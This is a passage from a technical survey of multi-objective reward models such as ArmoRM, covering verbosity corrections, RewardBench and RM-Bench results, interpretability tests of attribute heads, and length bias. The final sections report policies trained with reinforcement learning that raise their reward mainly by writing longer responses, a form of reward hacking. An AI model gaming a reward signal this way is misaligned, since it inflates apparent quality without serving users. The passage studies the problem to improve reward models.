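Each attribute has its own constant $\lambda_i$, chosen so that the adjusted score has zero correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset, UltraFeedback. With ordinary (Pearson) correlation, $\lambda_i$ would be $\text{Cov}(r_i, v)/\text{Var}(v)$, the slope of a line fitted to the attribute score as a function of verbosity. Wang, Xiong and colleagues used Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the responses on the two scores. This gives no simple formula for $\lambda_i$, so it must be found by numerical search.

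The combined score becomes

$$R = \sum_i g_i r_i - \Big(\sum_i g_i \lambda_i\Big) v$$

and the second term brings back the negative weight on verbosity that the softmax rules out. This is how the verbosity head in the model card's example ends up at −0.109.

The adjustment has several weak points, aside from whether zero correlation is the right target. Because it uses averages over UltraFeedback, some adjusted scores may still rise with verbosity on a particular kind of prompt. The gating network could then learn to give those attributes more weight, since the preferences it is trained on may favor length. Rank correlations also don't add up the way covariances do, so the combined score can still correlate with verbosity even if each attribute's rank correlation is zero. Finally, $v$ is only a head's estimate of verbosity. For the list of synonyms in the model card, the head predicted 1.3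 and the human rating was 2.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A prompt gets weights of 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for correctness, and the adjustment constants are 0.5 for helpfulness and 0.3 for correctness. The policy has written three responses:

| Response | Helpfulness | Correctness | Verbosity | Combined score, unadjusted | Combined score, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
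| A: short and correct | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.502 |
| B: long and wrong | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.322 |
| C: long and correct | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.472 |

Without the adjustment, A scores $0.8 \times 0.60 + 0.2 \times 0.80 = 0.64$. With it, A's helpfulness falls to $0.60 - 0.5 \times 0.30 = 0.45$ and its correctness to $0.80 - 0.3 \times 0.30 = 0.71$, so the combined score is $0.8 \times 0.45 + 0.2 \times 0.71 = 0.502$.

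The unadjusted ranking is C, B, A, which puts the long wrong response (B) above the short correct one (A). The adjustment corrects this by moving A above B, but it also moves A above C, the best of the three. Best-of-n would then return A, the second-best response.

The total penalty on verbosity in this example is $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.46$ per point. A ranks above B when the penalty is greater than 0.1, and C ranks above A when it is less than 0.4, so any penalty between 0.1 and 0.4 gives the right order of C, A, B. For instance, at a penalty of 0.25, C scores 0.64, A scores 0.565 and B scores 0.49.

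ArmoRM's rule sets the constants to remove the correlation with verbosity, which doesn't ensure that they fall in that range. Some of that correlation may come from undeserved credit for length, and some from longer responses in UltraFeedback being better. Removing all of it penalizes a response like C for detail that helps the reader. Finding the right penalty requires examples in which someone has separated length from quality, a difficulty that later correction methods also face.

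### Accuracy on RewardBench

*RewardBench* (2024) consists of prompts that each have one chosen and one rejected response, covering chat, reasoning and safety. In many pairs, the chosen response is better for a subtle but checkable reason, such as a bug or a false statement in the rejected one. A reward model gets a pair right if it scores the chosen response higher, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

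The scores as of June 2024 compare ArmoRM with the single-score model that supplied its backbone and with NVIDIA's much larger model:

| Category | ArmoRM (8B) | ArmoRM's single-score parent (8B) | Nemotron-4-340B-Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 96.9 | 99.4 | 95.8 |
| Chat Hard | 76.8 | 65.1 | 87.1 |
| Safety | 92.2 | 87.8 | 91.5 |
| Reasoning | 97.3 | 86.4 | 93.7 |
| Prior sets | 74.3 | 74.9 | 67.4 |
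| Overall, with prior sets at half weight | 89.0 | 83.6 | 89.3 |
| Overall, without prior sets | 90.8 | 84.7 | 92.0 |

ArmoRM improved on its parent mostly in Chat Hard and Reasoning, where it gained 11 to 12 points. It did slightly worse on the easy Chat pairs, which the parent ranked almost perfectly. The gating network's training data included about 80,000 pairs of mathematical reasoning steps and 50,000 pairs of code responses, which may explain part of the gain in Reasoning.

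NVIDIA reports 92.0 for Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, while Wang, Xiong and colleagues list the same model at 89.3. The two figures use the same category scores, but NVIDIA's leaves out the prior sets, which are test portions of older preference datasets. Wang, Dong and colleagues defend the omission on two grounds. The prior sets favor models trained on the matching training portions, and some of these datasets probably contain many labeling errors, since models often score no higher than 70% on them even after training on them. These are good reasons, but leaving the sets out also helps Nemotron, increasing its lead over ArmoRM from 0.3 points to 1.2.

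Scores on the benchmark kept rising, and by October 1, 2024, a 70B model that Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained on both ratings and preferences had scored 94.1, the highest of more than 140 models. With so many models above 90, differences of a point or two no longer meant much.

### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test with 1,865 prompts. For most of them, a reward model has to give one correct response a higher score than three incorrect ones, so guessing yields 25%. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished requests that people sent to chatbots, so models are less likely to have been trained on them. Scores average about 20 points lower than on the original benchmark.

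The test has six categories: factuality, precise instructions (such as answering without the letter "u"), mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and ties. The ties category uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. To do well, a reward model must score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers must exceed the gaps among the right ones.

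Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, compared existing reward models with their own series of single-score models on both benchmarks and five others:

| Model | Type | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM (8B) | 19 attribute heads and a gating network | 90.4 | 66.5 | 67.4 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | Trained on ratings and preference pairs | 93.9 | 76.7 | 71.6 |
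| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | Single-score | 93.1 | 71.8 | 69.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | Single-score | 85.2 | 61.3 | 70.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Single-score | 93.7 | 78.2 | 79.3 |

ArmoRM is now well behind the best models of its size. The single-score Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B leads Malik and colleagues' table of top models with 84.1 on RewardBench 2, and URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, a newer model with attribute heads, scores 73.9. Neither that table nor Liu, Zeng and colleagues' main comparison includes Nemotron-4-340B-Reward. ArmoRM's published score on RewardBench 2 may be too high. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski got a result 4.8 points lower when they ran its combined score on the benchmark, while their results for the other models they checked were within a point of the published scores.

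The comparisons here do not show that separate attribute scores make a reward model worse, because none of them uses multi-objective and single-score models trained on the same data. The newer Skywork models learned from 26 million preference pairs, which people and language models had selected from a pool of 40 million, and Liu, Zeng and colleagues attribute the models' success to the size and quality of this data. Even the Skywork model with 0.6 billion parameters has a higher seven-benchmark average than ArmoRM, although it scores lower on both versions of RewardBench.

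A high RewardBench score is weak evidence of good performance on other benchmarks. Across 31 open models, Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that improvements from about 80 to above 90 on RewardBench didn't consistently come with improvements on the other benchmarks. Malik and colleagues suspect that developers had been optimizing for the first version of RewardBench, since its scores correlate less closely with RewardBench 2 scores for outside models than for models Malik's team trained. Wang, Dong and colleagues seem to have chosen their attribute weights using RewardBench, which is a mild form of such optimization.

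### What a weighted sum cannot express

In a weighted sum, a high score on one attribute can make up for a low score on another at a constant rate. This is unsuitable when a low score on one attribute should be enough to reject a response. Suppose the weights for an ordinary prompt are 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. A dangerous response that scores 0.95 for helpfulness and 0.10 for safety gets a total of 0.695, while a harmless one that scores 0.50 and 0.60 gets 0.53 and ranks lower. A much larger safety weight would reverse this order, but then tiny differences in safety would also decide the ranking between two harmless responses.

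For Llama 2, a family of language models released in 2023, Meta instead trained separate reward models for safety and helpfulness and switched between their scores. The combined score was the safety score if the prompt came from a set designed to provoke unsafe answers, or if the response's safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise it was the helpfulness score. The dangerous response above therefore gets 0.10 and the harmless one gets 0.50. Unlike ArmoRM's gating network, the switch depends on the response as well as the prompt, so it can give a low score to a dangerous answer to a harmless question. Its weakness is that the combined score can change abruptly at the threshold. For a prompt outside the unsafe set, a response with a helpfulness score of 0.95 gets 0.95 whether its safety score is 0.16 or 0.99, but only 0.14 if its safety score is 0.14.

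A weighted sum can also keep a balanced response from ranking first. Suppose a medical question has three answers. A detailed but reckless one scores 1.0 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a refusal scores 0 for helpfulness and 1.0 for safety, and a careful partial answer scores 0.45 on both. If the helpfulness weight is $w$ and the safety weight is $1-w$, the combined scores are $w$, $1-w$ and 0.45. Either $w$ or $1-w$ is at least 0.5, so the careful answer never ranks first, whether a developer or a gating network sets the weights.

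Multiplying the two scores gives 0, 0 and 0.20, and the careful answer comes first. For reward models whose scores can be any number, a similar rule first passes each score through a transform and then adds the results:

$$s = \sum_i \log \sigma(r_i - t_i)$$

The constant $t_i$ marks the level at which a response has an even chance of meeting criterion $i$, and $\sigma(r_i - t_i)$ acts as the probability that it does. Adding the logarithms of these probabilities is equivalent to multiplying them, so the combined score measures the chance that the response meets every criterion, assuming the criteria are independent. With both thresholds at 0, a response that scores 5 and −2 beats one that scores 1 and 1 in a plain sum, 3 to 2, but its chance of meeting both criteria is only 12%, against 53% for the balanced response. Raising its −2 to −1 would more than double that chance, while raising its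 5 to 6 would barely change it.

The independence assumption is a problem for attributes like those in HelpSteer2, where helpfulness and correctness ratings are closely related. A single factual error would usually lower both scores, so the rule would count it twice.

Some attributes are best in the middle of their range, which a linear weight cannot represent. With a weight of −0.4 on verbosity, a grade of 0 always adds more to the score than a grade of 2, and with any positive weight, a 4 adds the most. Wang, Dong and colleagues found that mid-range ratings worked better in SteerLM, a method that trains a policy to write responses with requested attribute ratings. They got better responses by requesting 2 for verbosity and complexity than by requesting 4 for both, while keeping the other three attributes at 4. The second version of the method uses the reward model to estimate the probability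 that a response has the requested ratings, and gives matching responses more influence in training. If the requested verbosity is 2, a response with a predicted verbosity of 2 counts for more than one at 0 or 4.

The value of one attribute can also depend on another. Extra detail is worth more when it is correct, but in the worked example, B and C both lose 0.368 because they have the same verbosity score. A rule could instead subtract $k \times v \times (1 - \text{correctness})$, which penalizes verbosity more when the correctness score is low. With the invented scores above, any $k$ between about 0.23 and 2 gives the right order, a much wider range than for the plain penalty. This only works if the correctness head gives B, which is wrong, a low score.

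Scores on incompatible scales cause a more practical difficulty. To build the multi-turn conversations in HelpSteer2, Wang, Dong and colleagues chose among 16 candidate replies using scores from two reward models and a language model's estimate of how well each reply led into the user's next message. They ranked the candidates on each score and kept the one with the best average rank. This method needs no weights or common scale, but it ignores how far apart the scores are, and which of two replies ranks higher can depend on the other candidates. Suppose reply A beats reply B on two of the three scores. If they are the only candidates, A wins with an average rank of 1.33 to B's 1.67. If two more replies rank below both A and B on those two scores but between B and A on the third, A's average rank worsens to 2 while B's stays at 1.67, so B wins.

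More elaborate rules also increase the effect of an error in a single head on the combined score. If the safety head wrongly gives a harmless response 0.10 instead of 0.60, a weighted sum with a safety weight of 0.3 lowers the combined score by 0.15. Llama 2's switch would use the 0.10 as the combined score, even if the helpfulness score were 0.95.

The limits of weighted sums matter less when one attribute is itself an overall judgment. HelpSteer2's guide describes helpfulness as the overall quality rating, so raters can give a beautifully written but useless answer a 0 and value detail only where it is correct. A helpfulness head can learn these judgments directly, without any rule for combining attributes. This may be partly why Wang, Bukharin and colleagues' helpfulness-only model did at least as well on RewardBench as their model with all five attributes.

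## Whether the heads measure what their names say

A reward model trained only on helpfulness ranks responses about as well as one with five attribute heads, so much of the reason to use separate heads is that people can interpret their scores. Each head is named after the ratings it was trained to predict, so a developer can't conclude from a high correctness score alone that a response is correct. The correctness head measures correctness if its score falls when a response becomes less correct and stays about the same when something else changes, such as length.

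A head can agree closely with human ratings of an attribute without measuring that attribute. Helpfulness and correctness ratings correlate at 0.94 in HelpSteer2, so a correctness head that predicted helpfulness ratings perfectly, with no separate information about correctness, would still account for 88% of the variation in correctness ratings ($0.94^2 = 0.88$). A useful test needs responses that are strong on one attribute and weak on the other.

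### Right and wrong answers in three styles

Liu and colleagues designed RM-Bench, the source of the example about Schrödinger's cat, to supply such responses. It has 1,327 prompts: 529 in math, 441 in safety, 228 in code and 129 in open-ended chat. Each prompt has a right answer and a wrong one. For math and code, the researchers sampled GPT-4o repeatedly and kept one answer that matched the answer key or passed the unit tests and one that didn't. For chat, they got GPT-4o to insert factual errors into correct answers, and people confirmed the errors. For safety, the right response refuses a harmful request or answers a harmless one that sounds alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game.

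Each answer comes in three styles. The original is detailed and uses Markdown, the marks that produce headings, bold text and lists. A plain version drops the Markdown, and a concise version summarizes the plain one. In chat, the right answers average 423, 351 and 40 tokens in these styles. The differences are much smaller in code, where even the concise answers average 503 tokens and the Markdown ones 664. Pairing every right version with every wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt, which fall into three groups:

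| | Wrong, concise | Wrong, detailed | Wrong, detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right, concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Right, detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Right, detailed with Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

As *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains, a reward model that judges content should do well on all three groups, while one that relies on length or Markdown will do well on Easy and badly on Hard. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy on each.

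The next table gives Liu and colleagues' original results for the first four models and results from *Open Rubric System* (2026) for the other three. The parent is the single-score model that supplied ArmoRM's backbone.

| Reward model | Type | Easy | Normal | Hard | Content effect | Style effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | Multi-objective | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
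| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | Multi-objective | 84.0 | 73.2 | 53.0 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Single-score | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| ArmoRM's parent | Single-score | 86.5 | 71.3 | 43.3 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| ArmoRM | Multi-objective | 80.4 | 71.5 | 55.8 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Single-score | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 1.07 | 0.44 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Single-score | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 1.64 | 0.39 |

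The last two columns come from a rough calculation. Suppose the gap between the right and wrong answers' scores varies randomly with a normal distribution. Right content shifts it up by $c$, and a richer style shifts it by $s$ in favor of whichever answer has it. Then

$$\text{Easy} \approx \Phi(c+s), \qquad \text{Normal} \approx \Phi(c), \qquad \text{Hard} \approx \Phi(c-s)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and both effects are in standard deviations of the gap. Normal accuracy gives $c$, and the difference between Easy and Hard gives $s$. The accuracies average over four domains of very different difficulty, so the results are only a summary.

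Among the 2024 models, the multi-objective ones depend less on style. Nemotron loses 25 points between Easy and Hard, and URM loses 31. The first Skywork model loses 42 and scores below chance on Hard, with only 28.4% accuracy in math and 30.7% in code. But Nemotron and URM are no better than Skywork at recognizing right answers when the styles match, since their content effects are slightly smaller.

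ArmoRM and its parent make a closer comparison because they share a backbone. Their Normal accuracies are almost equal, but ArmoRM's Hard accuracy is 12.5 points higher. ArmoRM's explicit correction for verbosity would be expected to have this effect, since it changes how the model treats long answers but adds no information about which answers are true. The comparison is shaky, though, because it mixes two sources. The sources agree exactly on Nemotron, but their Hard accuracies for two other models differ by 7 and 12 points.

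The newer single-score Skywork models do much better on Hard than any of the 2024 models. The calculation suggests that style still affects their scores. The best one has about the same style effect as ArmoRM but almost three times the content effect, so style seldom reverses its ranking. A reward model evidently doesn't need separate attribute heads to resist style, and good data and a strong content signal can help more than separate heads do.

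### Nemotron's correctness head

These accuracies describe whole models. To examine separate heads, Liu and colleagues plotted Nemotron's correctness scores against its verbosity scores for the concise and detailed plain-text answers. If the two heads measured what their names say, right answers would have higher correctness scores than wrong ones at either length, and detailed answers would have higher verbosity scores than concise ones, whether right or wrong.

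Correctness scores clearly separated right answers from wrong ones only in the safety domain, and overlapped heavily in math and code. The safety result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a refusal and a set of dangerous instructions differ in nearly every sentence, so a head can score them differently without detecting any factual errors.

A plot that pools prompts can make a head look worse than it is. If the right and wrong answers score 3.1 and 2.9 on one prompt and 2.1 and 1.9 on another, the head ranks both pairs correctly even though the two groups overlap. This is probably not the main explanation for Nemotron, which ranked only 59.8% of the math comparisons and 59.4% of the code comparisons correctly. (For multi-objective models, Liu and colleagues describe accuracy as an element-wise comparison of the attribute scores, so these figures may not match the ranking from any particular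 weighted sum.)

### Damaging one quality at a time

A more direct test is to make a good response worse in one respect and check which scores fall. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Multi-Head ProbeRM* with a reward model that has heads for accuracy, compliance with instructions, clarity, coverage, and fidelity to tone and context. The heads sit on a frozen Qwen3 backbone. Two language models graded the training responses from 1 to 5 on each quality, and each head learned to predict the average grade for its quality.

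For the test, a language model damaged 200 good responses in five separate ways, and people checked and corrected the edits. This is how the score for the damaged quality changed:

| Damaged quality | Average fall in the matching score | Responses whose matching score fell |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.153 | 88.0% |
| Compliance | 0.633 | 95.5% |
| Clarity | 0.929 | 100% |
| Coverage | 0.140 | 87.5% |
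| Fidelity | 0.174 | 100% |

For every type of damage, the matching score fell more than the other four. This is good evidence that the heads carry some specific information, and Wang, Wu and colleagues conclude that the heads distinguish the five qualities.

However, a developer has to reason in the other direction, from a low score to what is wrong with the response. Damaging compliance lowered the compliance score by 0.633, but damaging clarity lowered it by 0.858. A low compliance score could therefore easily mean that the response is unclear, so the head's name alone is a poor guide to the cause. The clarity edits may have been more severe, and some may have broken formatting instructions, which count toward compliance.

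Adding factual errors to responses lowered the accuracy score by only 0.15 points on a scale from 1 to 5, so any other difference between two responses that moves this score by more than 0.15 can outweigh an error. The test may slightly overstate the score's sensitivity to errors, since DeepSeek-4.1-flash, which made the edits, was also one of the two language models that graded the training data.

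The 8-billion-parameter version of this model scored 73.0% on RM-Bench overall, against 67.6% for ArmoRM in the same comparison. *Open Rubric System* reports an average of 82.6% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which uses the same base model but produces a single score.

### Rewriting a response twice

Testing whether a head is sensitive to length or tone requires responses that differ only in that attribute. A language model can lengthen each response, but the rewrite will usually change other things too, such as grammar or formatting.

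Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, deal with this by rewriting twice. For a short response $y$, they have GPT-4o write a longer version, then have it shorten that version again. The estimated effect of length on the reward $R$ is

$$R(\text{longer}(y)) - R(\text{shorter}(\text{longer}(y)))$$

The original response is not part of the comparison. The two remaining texts both have GPT-4o's clean formatting and slightly formal tone, so these unintended changes should cancel on average. A response that starts out long goes through the rewrites in reverse order.

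In one example, ArmoRM scores a list of the advantages of solid-state drives at 0.134 and GPT-4o's longer version at 0.174, a gain of 0.040. When the longer version is shortened again, it scores 0.163, so length accounts for only about 0.010 of the gain. The rest apparently came from GPT-4o's cleaner writing.

Reber and colleagues print eight randomly chosen examples from this test. The average length effect is 0.019 when each original is compared with its first rewrite, but 0.002 when the two rewrites are compared, with a positive effect in five examples and a negative one in three. Eight examples are far too few for a reliable estimate, but they show how a single rewrite can produce an apparent length bias.

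Reber and colleagues also tested RATE on a case where the expected answer was fairly certain. They used a film-review classifier as a stand-in reward model. It scores how positive a review is, so length should have almost no effect. They chose sets of reviews in which positive ones were increasingly likely to be long. The naive difference in score between long and short reviews grew with this correlation, while RATE's estimate stayed close to zero.

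For ArmoRM, the results on the four attributes were as follows:

- **Length.** RATE's estimate differs substantially from the naive one, and Reber and colleagues conclude that ArmoRM has mitigated the length bias. Its parent still has some, though less than the naive estimate suggests.
- **Complexity.** ArmoRM doesn't actively penalize complex responses. Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B, a single-score model designed to remove several of the parent's biases, also lost its length bias but began to penalize complexity.
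- **Helpfulness.** When the researchers selected data in which helpful responses were more often complex, the naive estimate rose. RATE's stayed nearly constant, as it should if it isolates helpfulness.
- **Sentiment.** In the ten examples that Reber and colleagues print from a set of chatbot conversations, the more positive version scores higher in eight, by an average of 0.020 over all ten.

The sentiment examples also show a weakness of the method. In one, GPT-4o made a description of a criminal justice degree more negative by changing what graduates are "able to" do into what they are "unable to" do, and the score fell from 0.107 to 0.039. In another, it turned popular vegetables into unpopular ones. These edits change the facts as well as the tone, and a good reward model should respond to a change in facts. Rewriting back doesn't remove the problem, because it reverses the change in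 facts along with the change in sentiment.

The same applies to length if GPT-4o adds useful details when it lengthens a response and removes them when it shortens it. GPT-4o also doesn't see the prompt when rewriting, which matters little for length but could matter a lot for helpfulness. The estimate is unbiased if the unintended changes add the same expected amount to the reward in both rewrites, independently of the attribute under study.

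These results concern ArmoRM's final reward, which includes its gating network's weights and its verbosity correction. They support the claim that the whole system has little length bias, but they can't show that its correctness head is free of length bias. The same procedure would work on each head separately, and it is cheap, since rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

### Which parts of the model produce the score

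A third approach is to look inside the model. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, presents a software library for this and applies it to ArmoRM and to Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, a single-score model. Both have 32 layers, each with an attention component, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward component, which processes each position separately. The final hidden state is the sum of what these 64 components write to it, plus the initial representation of the last token. Since the score is a weighted sum of the hidden state, it splits up in the same way:

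$$r = w^\top h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{32} \left( w^\top a_\ell + w^\top m_\ell \right) + b$$

Here $w$ is the vector of output weights, $h_0$ is the initial representation, $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are the outputs of the attention and feed-forward components in layer $\ell$, and $b$ is a constant. Each term is the attribution of one component. (The formula treats a final rescaling step as part of $w$.)

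Nadaf used groups of RewardBench pairs to represent helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity, and found the ten components with the largest attributions for each group. Any two of ArmoRM's lists share six to eight of their ten components (a Jaccard similarity of 0.43 to 0.67), and any two of Skywork's share nine or ten (0.82 to 1.00).

Nadaf's analysis shows that ArmoRM uses somewhat different components to score safety pairs and correctness pairs. This is weak evidence that ArmoRM has specialized components for each attribute, because Nadaf used the average of the model's 19 sets of output weights as $w$. The analysis therefore compares four kinds of test pair as scored by one averaged head, and its result could be true even if the safety head and the correctness head were nearly identical.

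Attribution also predicted causal effects poorly. To measure a component's causal effect, Nadaf replaced its output on the preferred response with its output on the other response, ran the rest of the model, and recorded how much the score changed. The average correlation between the rankings of components by attribution and by causal effect was −0.03 in ArmoRM and −0.26 in Skywork. For helpfulness in Skywork, the last feed-forward component had the largest attribution, but the first had the largest causal effect.

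Each of these correlations comes from a single preference pair, so the exact values mean little. A large effect in the first layer is unsurprising, since all later computation depends on it, and it doesn't show that the first layer computes helpfulness. But the result undermines the simplest reading of the overlap figures, that the components on each list are the ones that determine how the model judges that attribute.

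The library's probes for biases such as length and flattery used only one to three pairs each. One effect size was infinite because it came from a single pair, which has no variation. These first results are too unreliable to use, and Nadaf recommends at least 30 pairs per bias.

### Why the heads move together

Some correlation between heads is legitimate. A wrong answer is usually less helpful, so a good correctness head and a good helpfulness head should often agree. But at least two other causes produce the same pattern.

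The raters are probably one reason that ratings for different attributes correlate. The same person grades a response on all five HelpSteer2 attributes, and someone who likes the response overall may grade it higher on everything, which psychologists call the halo effect. This could account for part of the 0.94 correlation between helpfulness and correctness, but the ratings alone aren't enough to determine how much. The effect can't be equally strong for every attribute, since verbosity and helpfulness ratings barely correlate. Language models used as raters could have the same bias.

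The other cause is the shared backbone. If two heads have weights $w_j$ and $w_k$, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the hidden state $h$, then

$$\text{Cov}(w_j^\top h,\; w_k^\top h) = w_j^\top \Sigma\, w_k$$

Two heads can use different numbers in the hidden state and still produce strongly correlated scores. If one head uses only the first number and the other only the second, and those two numbers correlate at 0.9 across responses, the scores do too. Inspecting only the weights would wrongly suggest that the heads are independent.

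There is some evidence of such overlap. For each of the four attributes, Nadaf measured the direction in which the hidden state changes from the worse response to the better one. The cosine similarities between these directions ranged from 0.34 to 0.95 in ArmoRM and from 0.53 to 0.92 in Skywork, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. In both models, then, improving one attribute tends to change the hidden state in partly the same direction as improving another.

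This helps explain why a head can be accurate on ordinary data and fail on RM-Bench. If the backbone represents general quality clearly and factual errors weakly, a correctness head will rely mostly on general quality. It will do well as long as general quality correlates with correctness. RM-Bench removes that correlation by pairing fluent, detailed writing with a wrong answer.

Correlated heads may not hurt ranking. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) assumes in its theoretical analysis that the combined attribute scores correlate positively with overall preference, which would let one kind of training help the other. The same correlation makes it harder to treat the attribute scores as separate measurements.

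Splitting a score into named parts may not change the ranking much. If several linear heads learn from the same responses by least squares, the average of their predictions equals the prediction of a single head trained on the average rating. Wang, Wu and colleagues ran nearly this comparison, with a slightly different loss and bounded outputs. Across four benchmarks and two model sizes, five heads averaged 67.0% and a single head 66.4%.

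### What a high correctness score tells a reader

A high correctness score means that the response resembles those that raters graded as correct. The score's accuracy varies by subject. Given one right and one wrong response to a safety prompt, Nemotron ranks the right one higher 87.5% of the time. In math it does so about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, so an answer key or a working calculation is much better evidence of correctness. Unit tests are likewise much better evidence for code.

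The score is more informative when the compared responses answer the same prompt and have similar length and formatting. A concise answer that scores slightly below a long one with headings may well be the correct one. Even when the responses are matched, an older model like Nemotron scores the wrong one higher more than a quarter of the time on RM-Bench.

High scores on several attributes are also weaker evidence of a good response than they seem, because the scores may not be independent. When the heads share a backbone and were trained on ratings from the same people, a fluent but mistaken answer can score well on helpfulness, correctness and coherence all at once.

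## Length bias

A mistaken answer can score well on several attributes at once because it is long, and the preference for length can begin with the raters.

### Where the preference comes from

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed ratings that 1,396 people gave to 29,347 chatbot responses. Participants first said how much they cared about seven qualities, such as factuality and creativity. They then compared up to four responses to the same prompt and rated each from 1 to 100. Length wasn't one of the seven qualities, but it was associated with the ratings at least as strongly as text features the researchers chose to represent those qualities. In written comments, 24% of participants asked for longer or more detailed answers and 7% for shorter ones. The median response had only 57 words, so many of the requests for more were probably reasonable.

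*Peering Through Preferences* (2023) reports that neither its human nor its AI ratings rose with response length. But it also describes annotators preferring a response that made two points and then paraphrased them to one that made the same points only once. The paraphrases added no information, so this preference is a clearer sign of length bias than a correlation between length and ratings would be.

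In preference pairs, the chosen response also tends to be the longer one. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) found this in 58% of test pairs from a dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. A program that always picked the longer response would therefore be 58% accurate on those pairs. *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) describes length as this kind of shortcut. Held-out pairs from the same dataset have the same skew, so an ordinary accuracy test rewards the shortcut, and the damage appears only when a policy is trained to raise the score.

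### Verbosity in the attribute ratings

For HelpSteer and HelpSteer2, Wang, Dong and colleagues published the correlation of helpfulness ratings with several other measures:

| | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of helpfulness with verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Correlation of helpfulness with response length | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Correlation of helpfulness with complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
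| Average response length, in characters | 497 | 1,493 |

In HelpSteer2, length accounts for less than 1% of the variation in helpfulness. Wang, Dong and colleagues conclude that verbosity influenced these raters less than those who rated the original HelpSteer dataset. The difference may also arise because HelpSteer2's responses are three times as long. Zhao and colleagues fitted a curve to reward model scores as a function of length. It rose steeply for short responses, flattened for longer ones and sometimes dipped slightly at the end. If human ratings follow a similar curve, length will correlate more strongly with helpfulness in a dataset of short responses than in one of long responses.

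These figures cover only helpfulness. Correctness ratings correlate with helpfulness at 0.94, but from that alone, their correlation with verbosity could be anywhere from −0.28 to 0.39.

There is less evidence about length bias in UltraFeedback. ArmoRM's verbosity adjustment relies on this dataset, but Wang, Xiong and colleagues published no correlation coefficients, and they describe the heads' predictions rather than GPT-4's grades.

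Predicted scores for two attributes can correlate more strongly than the ratings used for training, because a head averages out random disagreement between raters. Dividing a correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities roughly corrects for this noise. If HelpSteer's raters were as reliable as a single HelpSteer2 rater (0.62 for helpfulness and 0.44 for verbosity), the correction would raise the correlation between the two attributes from 0.26 to about 0.49. For HelpSteer2's three-rater averages, it only raises the correlation from 0.06 to 0.08. The correction assumes that a rater's errors on the two attributes are independent, which is doubtful when the same person grades both. Still, it suggests that heads trained on HelpSteer could have a sizeable length preference and that heads trained on HelpSteer2 should have little, unless they inherit one from the backbone.

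### How much of the reward gain came from length

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) is the founding study of length bias. Earlier researchers had noticed that responses grew longer during reinforcement learning, but had mostly dismissed this as a side effect of the algorithm. Singhal's team trained Llama-7B policies against single-score reward models on three datasets: WebGPT (long-form questions with human labels), Stack (technical questions with labels from upvotes), and RLCD (conversations in which a language model wrote deliberately better and worse replies).

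To separate length from everything else, they sorted responses into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared scores before and after training within each bucket:

$$\text{gain at equal length} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left(\bar r_b^{\,\text{after}} - \bar r_b^{\,\text{before}}\right)$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of responses in bucket $b$, $N$ is the total number of responses, and $\bar r_b$ is the bucket's average score. Suppose training raises the average score of short responses from 1.0 to 1.1 and of long responses from 2.0 to 2.1. If it also turns nearly all short responses into long ones, the overall average rises from about 1.0 to 2.1. The gain at equal length is 0.1, or 9% of the increase, and the other 91% comes from longer responses.

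| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pairs in which the chosen response is longer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of score and length within a prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before and after training, in tokens | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate over the untrained policy, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
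| Win rate over the untrained policy, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate for the longest of eight untrained responses | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The 2.0% for WebGPT is the most striking figure but also the least reliable, because few responses from before and after training had similar lengths. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share was 15.1%. On Stack, responses were already near the length limit, so the policy could gain less by writing more.

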